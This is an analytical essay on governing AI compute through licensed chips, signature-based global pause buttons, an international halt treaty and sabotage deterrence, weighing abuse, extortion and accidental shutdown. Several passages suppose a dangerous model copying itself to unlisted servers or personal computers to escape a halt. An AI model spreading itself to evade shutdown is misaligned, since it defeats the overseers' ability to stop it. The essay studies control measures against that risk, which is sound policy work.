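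How much discretion officials have depends on the chip's design. If the chip needs a licence only for very large training runs, an official who refuses one delays a project but leaves the company's existing services running. If it needs a licence to do anything, the official can close the company. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the study, describes a region lock, which uses timed signals to make a chip stop outside permitted areas. The authority could choose the areas but couldn't single out a device within them. This limit requires signals that don't identify the chip, and an authority might refuse to answer anonymous signals.

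Companies could also bind themselves. Two rivals might each set their own chips to block training runs above a certain size for the next month, on condition that the other did the same. Neither could withdraw early, and no outside authority would gain any power over them. This would not restrain a developer who won't agree.

### Who approves new rules

A ruleset needs updating as AI changes, and whoever can update it can change what everyone's chips will do. Aarne and Petrie suggest this procedure:

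1. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, agrees on an update. The manufacturer has already put their public keys into each guarantee processor.
2. Every approver signs the update. The processor rejects it if any signature is missing.
3. The update contains its own expiry date, perhaps three months away. If the owner hasn't installed a newer one by then, the chip locks down.
4. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

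The procedure works like a uniform offline licence with a three-month term, because the same signatures serve every chip. It also makes rules hard to tighten, because any approver can veto a new restriction. The approver least worried about AI therefore decides how strict the rules become. A larger group of approvers gives more protection against abuse, but it is slower and more likely to include someone who objects.

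The approvers can also cause a halt by letting the rules expire. If there are three approvers and an extension needs two signatures, any two can refuse to sign, and every chip will lock down when the current rules run out. Aarne and Petrie worry that two could use this threat to extract concessions from the third, though they note that some people might welcome such a threat as a way to make powerful states share the benefits of AI or take more care.

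Letting any one approver extend the rules would remove that threat. But after all three had agreed on stricter rules, one government could exempt its own data centres by extending the old ones for them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips should prove which version of the rules they are running, so that other governments could notice.

Another option is to let a large majority of states change the rules. If there are ten votes and a change needs seven, a state needs at least four votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on enough votes for a veto. Smaller states could share a veto.

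### Aiming a general rule at one company

The hardware does not guarantee that a rule is fair. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to ensure neutrality, and warn that a controlling majority could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. A rule could target a company in the same way and still be worded generally, like Texas's truck limits. Google designs its own AI chips, so a limit on that design would mainly affect Google and the customers who rent from it. A size limit on training runs could likewise affect only one developer.

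Better technology could make this easier. Petrie and colleagues hope that guarantee processors will eventually detect how a developer designed and trained a model, so that rules can target the most dangerous methods. But those methods might belong to one laboratory, and a rule against them could be a sensible precaution or an attack on that laboratory. An outsider would have trouble telling which, particularly if the experts who advised on the rule worked for the laboratory's competitors.

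Requiring several governments to agree protects a company only if one of them wants to protect it. A company with its own government's support may in effect have a veto, but one that has criticised its government doesn't, and other governments may have little reason to defend it. Multi-party approval therefore does more to stop states from misusing the system against each other than to protect companies and critics from their own governments.

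Dalrymple's original plan addressed this by including permanent limits on what future rules could do. Petrie and colleagues think such limits are probably infeasible at first. Engineers would have to define ideas such as "back door" in precise technical terms and write nearly flawless software to enforce the limits, since nobody could correct it later. The governments setting the rules might also refuse to limit their own power.

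Aarne and Petrie discuss a simpler safeguard, a ratchet that lets rules become looser but never stricter. It would prevent anyone from adding an abusive restriction or a new off switch later. But it would also prevent anyone from tightening the rules in response to new dangers, so the first rules would have to be very strict. A majority might still favour certain companies by loosening the rules only for the kinds of work those companies did.

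Another safeguard is a permanent minimum of permitted computing, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. A chip without a current licence or ruleset could still run in a small cluster, or run particular models that the authorities had permanently approved. This would reduce collateral shutdown, because a hospital could keep using an approved diagnostic model during a general halt. But the authorities couldn't revoke their approval, and people may discover that a model is dangerous only after years of use. If the self-copying model were on the approved list, the halt wouldn't stop it.

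### Stolen keys and accidental lockouts

Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license any chip that accepted it. If the authority lost the key, chips with Petrie's embedded design would stop for good once their allowances ran out, because the matching public key is a permanent part of their circuits and can't be replaced. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, strict physical security and specialised hardware to hold the keys. Extra backups make loss less likely, but they also give thieves more places to steal the key from.

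Several authorities could share the responsibility. If there are *n* key holders and a chip needs signatures from *k* of them to run, then stopping it takes refusals from

*n* − *k* + 1

holders. With five holders, the choice of *k* has these effects:

| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop | Keys a thief would need | Chance of an accidental stop at each renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
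| 3 | 3 | 3 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | about 1 in 20 |

The last column assumes that each holder fails to sign 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If all five signatures were needed every week, the chips would stop by accident two or three times a year. But the failures might not be independent, because a war or a large power cut could affect several holders at once.

Requiring all five signatures protects well against theft and makes it easy to stop a dangerous system, but it lets any one holder shut down a company if licences name individual chips. Requiring only one signature protects companies from a hostile holder, but a single friendly government could keep its own developer running while everyone else stopped. Requiring three of five is a compromise, since it takes a majority either to halt a company or to exempt it.

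Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a single theft. This could make a uniform scheme targeted again, because if one company bought an entire batch, the authority could stop that company by withholding one signature. Aarne and Petrie recommend, for a separate security reason, that manufacturers mix devices at random before shipping them. Mixing would also reduce this risk, because every large company would then own chips from many batches.

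Power cuts are a further risk, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its remaining allowance when it switches off. After a blackout, a data centre would need new licences for all its chips before it could resume work, possibly while its communications were still down.

### What exists and how long it would take

Petrie wrote or co-wrote all the designs described in detail here and contributed to the workshop report by O'Gara and colleagues, so the agreement among these papers isn't independent confirmation. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed the wider literature in April 2026 and rated how close 20 hardware-based mechanisms were to practical use. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

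| Rating in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies cutting off customers, export controls, physical inspections |
| Near-term | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Off switches in chips, secure meters, licences that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

Mechanisms in the third group are plausible but have no working prototype, while the fourth group has no clear path to one. The H100 already has parts of the technology, such as counters that record its operations and a system that rejects unauthorised firmware, but Nvidia did not design them to resist a determined owner. Ansari also rates remote shutdown as politically speculative, because countries that import chips may not accept a switch controlled by the few countries that make them. China's complaint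 about the H20 suggests this objection is realistic.

Even a finished design would take years to have an effect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the study's second part, estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading AI chips. Older chips would then remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole changeover would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers began this month, it would finish between about August 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four years for the chips to become widespread.

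Petrie and Aarne's figures depend on the world's stock of chips continuing to grow very fast. If the stock doubled every ten months and every new chip had an off switch, the old chips would be only a sixteenth of the total after 40 months. But if owners kept all the old chips running, those chips could still do as much computing as the whole world could at the start, and better algorithms would let owners do more with it.

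Governments could shorten the wait by adding the controls to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the component that connects a chip to the network, which Amazon already does in some Nvidia systems for other purposes. They think firmware and software changes would be faster still, but less secure. Aarne and Petrie also propose a census of older chips, followed by inspections and, where possible, a recall to fit the new hardware. Without such measures, even a uniform halt would stop companies that had bought new chips but not competitors using older ones.

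## Vitalik Buterin's all-or-nothing pause

Most designs for licensed chips would let an authority choose whom to stop. To prevent this, Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposed in *d/acc* that large AI computers everywhere should need new signatures each week from three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work on every machine, so the bodies could only stop all of them or none.

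The essay's title stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. This is the view that people should speed up technologies that protect them, without giving more power to a central authority. A global off switch fits awkwardly with that view. Buterin offered it in reply to critics in the AI safety community who argued that superintelligent AI could arrive in about six years, before those defences were ready. He preferred liability rules, under which people who use, supply or build an AI system would have to pay for the harm it does, and the owners of any equipment it hijacks might have to pay too. He would support the off switch if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

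### Three signatures a week

The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, so that people have time to prepare. Windows Central reports Buterin's name for this, a "global soft pause button". It would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware but leave consumer devices alone.
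2. Once a week, each of three major international bodies signs a message that lets the hardware keep running. At least one of the bodies has no military ties.
3. The trusted chip checks the signatures, as in other offline licensing schemes. If any of the three is missing, the hardware stops.
4. The signatures do not name a device, so a set that works on one machine works on all of them.

Because consumer hardware is exempt, an all-or-nothing switch could cut computing by 90 per cent rather than 100. Industrial hardware would stop completely, while laptops and other small machines would keep running. The bodies could also ration computing by time. If they signed one week in ten, each industrial machine would do a tenth of its usual work over the year, but a dangerous model could run at full speed during the signed weeks.

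Even if the signatures work on every device, the three bodies could sign in secret and give the signatures to a single company, whose machines would run while everyone else's stopped. As an optional safeguard, Buterin mentions that the chips could demand a zero-knowledge proof (one that reveals nothing beyond the fact it proves) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger. Any rival could then copy them. Without this safeguard, the scheme stays uniform only as long as at least one of the three bodies refuses to join in such a plan.

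### Why Buterin wants no exemptions

Buterin thinks that if a superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, a military will most likely be responsible. Armed forces are willing to do frightening things, and they make mistakes. But a government that passes a safety law will by default exempt its own forces and the companies that work closely with them. Such an exemption is easy to add to a law ordering data centres to shut down, but impossible with a shared signature, because any signature that keeps a military's machines running keeps everyone else's running too.

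This argument is right about signatures but leaves out manufacturing. A government could order chips without the trusted component. Buterin suggests random inspections of hardware, but armed forces are probably the last organisations that would let foreign inspectors into their data centres. The scheme would still make an exemption harder to arrange, because a government would have to plan it with a chipmaker years ahead, whereas under an ordinary law it could add one during the crisis. Any part of a military that rented ordinary commercial computing would also stop with everyone else.

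Buterin contrasts the plan with export controls, which he thinks rest on the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side". He also rejects a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive lead in AI and then more or less force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. If limits are necessary, he would rather apply them to everyone equally and do the hard work of getting people to cooperate.

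Some of Buterin's other reasons are practical. The capability would do developers little harm until someone used it. Having to go online every week for a signature would be annoying enough that people would resist extending the scheme to home computers. And a limit on hardware should last longer than a limit on the cost of training. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and by the end of that year DeepSeek had trained its V3 model for about $6 million.

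That example also counts against Buterin's plan, because if the cost of training a given model fell from $100 million to $6 million, the saving would more than make up for a 90 per cent cut in computing. Buterin accepts that the plan has holes and is only a stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Chips also move from industrial to consumer use as they age, since hobbyists buy old server equipment once it becomes cheap. Someone who bought a retired AI chip for a home workstation would need the weekly signatures too.

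### Replies from other campaigners and critics

Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025, after the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. According to Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*, he replied that building a pause button that could later cut computing by 90 to 99 per cent would be better than slowing AI down immediately. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) adds that Buterin wanted rules to distinguish very large clusters from consumer hardware.

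Sanders's moratorium would impose burdens from the first day and leave existing data centres running. Buterin's pause button would impose little burden until somebody pressed it, but somebody would have to be willing to press it. The two policies could also conflict. The button works only on chips that have the trusted component, so a halt to construction would delay it because most of the world's chips would still be older ones. Others want to restrict chips without waiting for an emergency. The AI researcher David Krueger argues that voters want a pause on AI itself and that the pause should target chips (Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*).

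The opposite criticism is that any pause is a mistake. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the hardware company Extropic and argues for developing AI as fast as possible, debated Buterin in March 2026 on a podcast, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Verdon thinks broad technological progress is the best protection against monopoly, according to MEXC's *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*. His argument has some merit, because an equal pause for everyone would leave the leading company in the lead. Coinlive reports that Buterin told Verdon it would be worth delaying human-level AI by four years but not by 400, and that he doubted humanity could choose the slower path.

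In late 2026 Buterin argued with the blogger Scott Alexander about what to do if nobody agrees to a pause. Alexander defended what he calls Plan C, in which the AI companies most concerned about safety race ahead of the others, pause together just before AI becomes very dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that people should follow rules that would still make the world better if everyone followed them. Plan C fails that test, in his view, because every company can believe that it is the responsible one. If several companies believed this, each might see the others' progress as a threat, according to the summary of his argument in EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

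Alexander replied that his first choice had always been an agreed pause that included governments (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Both men therefore support a mutual pause, but they disagree about what a company should do when others refuse one. A device that needs three international bodies to cooperate doesn't help with that question.

In his 2026 essay, Buterin also suggests storing separate parts of a model's weights in different jurisdictions, so that no organisation controls the whole set. This resembles the three signatures, but it would allow targeted enforcement. If the model needed every part to run, any one of those jurisdictions could stop it without affecting its competitors. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes his broader programme as combining public access to models, distributed defences,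 cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

Critics of pause buttons have asked who would press them. Freese (2026), in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns*, argues that an AI company can't be trusted with the decision because its money and reputation depend on continuing, and that somebody outside the race needs legitimate authority to stop it. Buterin's three bodies would be outside the race, but he did not name them or explain who would choose them. Britain's government rejected calls for a national switch to stop AI in September 2026, and Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the objection that American AI would overtake the country anyway. Buterin's plan avoids that problem if it covers everyone.

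Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, also answers critics who think any regulation of AI chips would lead to a "global panopticon". The plan they criticised would let the United States and China know where all the chips were. Buterin's signatures would need less information, because a chip could check them without reporting its location or owner. Inspectors would still have to find the chips to check that they had the trusted component.

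### What a key holder stands to lose

Buterin's scheme should discourage abuse because anyone who stops a rival also stops themselves. Justice Jackson made a similar argument about general laws. A simple illustrative model, with invented figures, can test how far this protection goes. Suppose that a key holder would gain *g* by stopping a rival, that a uniform halt would cost the whole world *L*, and that the holder would bear a share *s* of that cost. The cost deters abuse when

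*s* × *L* > *g*

Suppose a government holds the key to a year's halt that would cost the world $1,000 billion, with 20 per cent of that, or $200 billion, falling on its own country. If crippling a foreign rival would be worth $50 billion to the government, abusing the halt for that purpose would cost more than it gained. If the government could instead stop only the rival, that might cost the world $40 billion, with 5 per cent of that, or $2 billion, falling on the government's own country. The gain from abuse would then be 25 times the cost.

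The same $200 billion also discourages a justified halt. Let *H* be the expected harm that a halt would prevent and *h* the holder's share of it. The world as a whole gains from a halt if *H* is greater than *L*, but a holder who thinks only of its own interests will act only if

*h* × *H* > *s* × *L*

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a model will cause $100 trillion of damage, so the expected harm, *H*, is $2 trillion, twice the cost of the halt. If 8 per cent of the damage would fall on the holder's country, the halt would save that country an expected $160 billion and cost it $200 billion. Its government would let the model run, and would act only if *H* were at least two and a half times the cost of the halt.

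The government might decide differently if the halt would also hurt the foreign rival. It would then gain $160 billion + $50 billion = $210 billion, which is more than the $200 billion cost, so it would make the right decision, though partly for a bad reason. A key holder would probably also hesitate less when a danger threatens to destroy it along with everyone else, provided that its officials believe the warning.

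The deterrent depends almost entirely on *s*. If the government secretly equipped its military and favoured companies with chips that ignore the signatures, and its share of the cost fell to 0.5 per cent, a halt would cost it $5 billion and still gain it $50 billion, so abuse would pay. This is a stronger argument against exemptions than fairness alone, because exempting a key holder removes the protection that everyone else relies on.

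A country that makes little use of AI is in a similar position even without an exemption, because a uniform measure doesn't necessarily burden all countries equally. If such a country bore 3 per cent of the cost of a halt, it would lose $30 billion, less than the $50 billion it might gain by weakening a rival that depended heavily on AI.

It's also unclear what *s* would be for an international body. Its staff probably use few AI chips and would lose little from a halt, so the deterrent would have to come from member governments that could punish them. By this reasoning, a body with no stake in AI would have the least to lose from abusing its power, even though it might seem the most neutral choice. A body controlled by the biggest users of AI would be the most restrained, but also the slowest to act in a real emergency.

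Requiring all three signatures makes the choice of bodies more important. Any one of them can cause a halt by withholding its signature, so the protection depends on restraint by the body with the strongest reason to misuse its power. Suppose two bodies would each bear 20 per cent of the cost of a halt and the third 0.5 per cent. The first two bodies' large shares would not deter the third from causing one. The model leaves out spite, miscalculation and the personal interests of officials, any of which could make abuse more likely than these figures suggest.

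### Accidental halts

The three bodies could also stop the world's AI by mistake. If each one independently fails to sign in 1 per cent of weeks, because of a technical fault or a missed meeting, the chance that all three sign in a given week is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.970

So everything halts in about 3 per cent of weeks. The chance of a 52-week year without a halt is 0.970 to the power of 52, or about 21 per cent, so the chance of at least one halt is about 79 per cent.

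If any two signatures were enough, an accident would require at least two bodies to fail in the same week. The chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1.5 per cent over a year.

| Signatures needed | Accidental halt in a given week | At least one in a year | Refusals needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | about 3% | about 79% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | about 0.03% | about 1.5% | 2 |
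| 1 of 3 | 1 in a million | about 0.005% | 3 |

The 1 per cent figure may be too pessimistic for a body whose main task is to sign one message a week. But under a three-of-three rule, each body could miss only about one week in 300 years if the chance of an accidental pause is to stay below 1 per cent a year. At the illustrative cost of $1,000 billion a year, each lost week would cost the world about $19 billion, and 1 per cent failure rates would lead to one or two such weeks a year.

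Frequent accidents would also make abuse easier to hide. A body that wanted to disrupt a rival's product launch could withhold its signature and blame a broken machine. If real failures happened every year, other governments would have trouble proving that it had withheld the signature deliberately.

Longer-lasting signatures would make accidental halts less likely. If each signature lasted four weeks and the bodies still signed every week, a body would have to miss four weeks in a row to cause a halt. If failures are independent, the chance of a body missing any particular four weeks is one in 100 million. But a deliberate halt could then take up to four weeks to work.

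### One body's power to extort

Under the three-of-three rule, any one of the three bodies could threaten to stop everything by withholding its signature unless it received money, a trade concession or access to a company's models. It would lose nothing by making the threat if the others gave in.

The threat's credibility again depends on *s*. Suppose a halt costs the world $19 billion a week. If the countries represented by the body making the threat would bear 1 per cent of that, they would lose about $190 million for each week it refused to sign. Everyone else would lose 99 times as much, so they might well prefer to pay. If its countries would bear half the cost, they would lose as much as everyone else, and the others could reasonably refuse to pay, expecting it to sign anyway. The first payment might also encourage the other two bodies to make their own demands.

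The danger grows once a real halt has begun. The signature requirement doesn't limit a halt to one or two years. Restarting the machines takes all three signatures, so any one of the bodies could prolong the halt indefinitely by withholding its own. Its officials could do this in good faith, if they disagreed with the others about whether AI had become safe. They would also have a very strong bargaining position, because by then everyone else would be desperate to restart.

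Under a two-of-three rule, extortion requires two bodies to conspire, but a body that sees a danger must also persuade another before it can act. Letting two bodies replace an uncooperative third would have the same effect, because they could replace it for raising a genuine alarm.

One compromise is to let a single body stop the machines briefly. The chips would normally need three signatures, but after two weeks without the third they would accept two for the following year. One worried body could then halt the machines for two weeks while it presented its evidence, but a longer halt would need the support of a second body. A blackmailer could still threaten a two-week halt, which at the same illustrative rate would cost about $38 billion. A body that halted the machines over a false alarm could not act alone again for a year.

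### Power cuts and older chips

Even with shared signatures, a government could stop one company by cutting the electricity to its data centre, seizing the building or blocking imports of replacement parts. Governments mostly have these powers already within their own borders, so Buterin's scheme does not add to them. Its advantage over licences that name individual chips is that it creates no new power to stop a single foreign company.

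Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, calls for mechanical circuit breakers with no internet connection that would cut power automatically in an emergency, without anyone making the decision. Rosenfeld contrasts them with kill switches that let governments or companies act selectively. An automatic breaker leaves no operator to bribe or blackmail, but whoever designs the trigger still decides in advance what counts as an emergency. Rosenfeld's breakers would also cut power to the internet as well as to AI, a much larger collateral shutdown than Buterin's.

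For now, governments would have to rely on such physical methods. David (in Somerville) (2026) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres. Such a pause would depend on legal orders, so it would allow the exemptions that Buterin wants to make difficult.

Older chips, which lack the trusted component, would also delay the pause button. If the world's stock doubles every ten months once every new industrial chip has the component, older chips will still make up 10 per cent of the total after about 33 months and 1 per cent after about 66. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such hardware to all leading chips would first take one to four years. A programme that began this month could therefore cut computing by 90 per cent from about September 2030 at the earliest, and by 99 per cent nearly three years later.

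The older chips would not be spread evenly across countries. A key holder whose country had kept many of them would lose less from a halt than its rivals, as if it had an exemption, and would have less reason to avoid one. A country could even build up a stock by buying as many chips as possible just before the rule took effect. Giving every country the same signatures would not prevent this, so the rule would also need to cover existing hardware, through recalls or declared limits on how many old chips each country could keep.

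## An agreed international halt

Governments could agree to find older chips and turn them off by hand, without waiting for built-in off switches. The most detailed plans for this come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. MIRI wants the halt to cover every country. But officials would still have to decide what counts as AI, which research is dangerous and which uses can continue, and very few governments would control those decisions.

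### What a halt would require

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by the MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), lists what governments would need to be able to do. They would have to find the chips, using manufacturers' sales records and inspections, and preferably move them into a small number of registered data centres. Inspectors or cameras would monitor those sites, and governments would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model. If dangerous models already existed, governments would also have to restrict running them and training them further, and keep their weights secure, because nobody can reliably recall a model once it has spread to private computers.

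Because algorithms keep improving, a long halt would also have to slow research. Barnett and colleagues suggest banning some lines of research, monitoring researchers' computers and tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for. They rated how ready each method was in 2025:

| Task | Technically ready | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving chips to registered sites | Secure location checks built into chips |
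| Controlling their use | Limits on training compute, controls at data centres | Chips that run models but can't train them | Controls built into chips, monitoring software |
| Slowing research | Tracking key researchers | Banning lines of research, monitoring researchers' computers | |

Tracking researchers is one of the most intrusive methods and also one of the most ready for use. Controls built into chips might make a halt less intrusive, but they are the furthest from use.

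*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed maximum. People could still use existing AI models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site.

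Sixteen H100s working at half their maximum speed perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second. To reach the banned level, they would need

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

or about four years. They would pass the lower threshold in about two weeks. The chip limit therefore makes the ban hard to break in secret, but does much less to enforce the approval requirement.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, in which governments stop the production of new AI chips and leave existing ones running. Rival states could check this with satellite images and electricity data, without anyone having to judge what each chip was doing. The halt would treat everyone equally from the day it began, but the companies that already owned most of the world's AI chips would keep them, and newcomers would have no new chips to buy.

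### What counts as AI, and what counts as safety

An AI halt has to leave most other computing alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest exempting chips that aren't specialised for AI, as US export controls do, and perhaps sites with only a few AI chips. But developers can increasingly spread one training run over several small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a site with 5,000 chips, which could contribute to a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

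Officials would then have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. One way is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection could carry text to and from users, but not the far larger volume of updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. This is close to a uniform rule, because the same limit applies to every group and no official has to approve the work.

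Inspectors could also account for what the chips have done. A data centre would keep a record of its work, and inspectors would rerun samples of that work on computers that both sides trusted. The data centre would then try to show that too little unexplained time remained for a forbidden run. This would be hard to show. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s running at full speed perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of that, the remaining 5 per cent would be 1.3 × 10^24, still more than the treaty's limit for a whole training run.

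Separating safety research from work that makes AI more capable is harder still, since the same experiment can serve both. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider where to draw the line if AI companies face a limit on the computing they spend on improving their models. They prefer to exempt some narrow safety work and product development, so that companies can use their remaining computing to make AI safer, though they note that counting everything a company does as capability work would be simple and hard to evade. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than allow work that speeds up AI development.

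That is a sensible preference when the danger is great, but it would stop some useful safety research. It also makes the exemption valuable, so every company would have a reason to describe its work as safety research. An official who favoured one company could accept its description and reject a competitor's.

### Unplugging a data centre

In an emergency, there might be no time for this sorting. Scher and Thiergart compare unplugging a whole data centre with unplugging particular servers. Cutting the power to the building is quick, and nobody needs to know which machine the dangerous model is on. But if the building also handles hospital records and card payments, those stop too. Unplugging only the AI servers would spare them, but someone would need an accurate list of those servers and enough time to reach them. If the model in the earlier example had copied itself to a server missing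 from the list, it would keep running.

Scher and Thiergart therefore advise against housing AI chips in the same place as ordinary services. Suppose ten data centres each devote half their space to AI and half to other work. An emergency halt that cut their power would stop all ten. If their owners moved all the AI into five of the buildings and the other work into the other five, the same halt would stop only the AI buildings and leave ordinary services running. The draft treaty's plan to gather AI chips at monitored sites could have a similar benefit. Separation wouldn't help a hospital whose diagnostic software was an AI model, because that model would be in one of the buildings that lost power.

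Keeping AI separate from other computing also makes a halt easier to abuse, because a government that could shut down AI without interrupting payments would face less anger at home. If each developer had its own building, an official could single one out by closing only that building. Developers that shared a building would have some protection from this, since cutting the power would stop them all, but each could also be shut down when a neighbour's model misbehaved.

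None of this helps much if a dangerous model has already spread to personal computers. For that case, Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics across a wide area, and launching large cyberattacks. They aren't sure such a shutdown is technically possible, and if it worked, it would also disable many systems other than AI.

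### Who would control a halt

Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The council could admit other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. The halt would cover everyone, but enforcement would target countries that tried to develop superintelligence anyway. They could face export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

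The obvious objection is that a body controlling the world's AI compute would itself be worth capturing. Permission to train a model or run a large data centre would become very valuable, as import permits did in Iraq under the embargo. Companies would lobby the council's members and the technical staff for approval. Washington and Beijing might quietly agree to exempt their own armed forces, and most other countries would have no vote on the council. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one model for a pause on large training runs. That treaty lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to all its other members.

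The council would also need broad discretion, because any fixed limit on compute would allow more capable models as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise the limit quickly, with advice from a panel of experts. The panel could lower it whenever a new model matched the previous best with less compute. This would tie changes to evidence, but somebody would still have to choose the tests used to compare models, and the people best qualified to do so might work for the companies subject to the halt.

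Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk" but think the present course is riskier. They argue that uncontrolled AI development could give a few people extreme power, through mass surveillance, propaganda and automated policing, and might end in extinction. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take much more intrusive measures, if it were possible at all.

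How convincing this is depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe seems. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and at that level the risk of a corrupt council looks small. Somebody who put the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably fear the council more. The treaty includes one real safeguard in that the United States and China would each verify the other's compliance independently. But like multi-party approval of chip rules, this would mostly protect the two governments from each other, and would do little for companies that neither government wanted to defend.

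The ban would also apply to the council's members, so anyone who captured the council would control today's AI but have no legal right to build anything stronger. The danger is that a member might secretly build stronger AI while the treaty stopped all its competitors from doing so.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers doubt that rival powers would ever agree to such a halt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another instead. If one country began a project that could give it overwhelming power, others would threaten to sabotage it, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on a training run to bombing the data centre. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.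 It combines deterrence with export controls and better security for model weights, to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other rogue groups.

This is targeted enforcement without a central authority. It needs no treaty, no global chip register and no council that someone could capture. It would leave ordinary AI work alone, and the major powers already have many of the necessary weapons. A government that expected sabotage might also decide that a race wasn't worth the money, or accept inspections to prove that its projects were harmless.

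Saboteurs would have difficulty knowing what to attack. Scher and Thiergart think that even inspectors would struggle to tell what chips are doing from outside signs such as power use if the owner was trying to deceive them. Spies would usually know less than inspectors. Suppose there are 1,000 large AI projects in the world, and 20 of them are secret attempts to build superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies correctly identify 90 per cent of those 20 and mistakenly suspect 5 per cent of the other 980. Their list of 67 suspects would contain 18 dangerous projects and 49 innocent ones. If they sabotaged every project on the list, nearly three-quarters of their targets would be innocent.

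States could wait for better evidence, but a fast-moving project might succeed first. The owner of a wrongly targeted data centre could not appeal beforehand and would probably get no compensation afterwards. A state could also call a project destabilising just to hold back a commercial competitor.

Escalation is the greater danger. A government could blame a rival for a training run that failed because of a software fault, and retaliate. Bombing a data centre on another country's territory would be an act of war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that they build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These precautions would help, but a government that thought losing the race meant permanent defeat might still fight back.

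### A shared ceiling on capability

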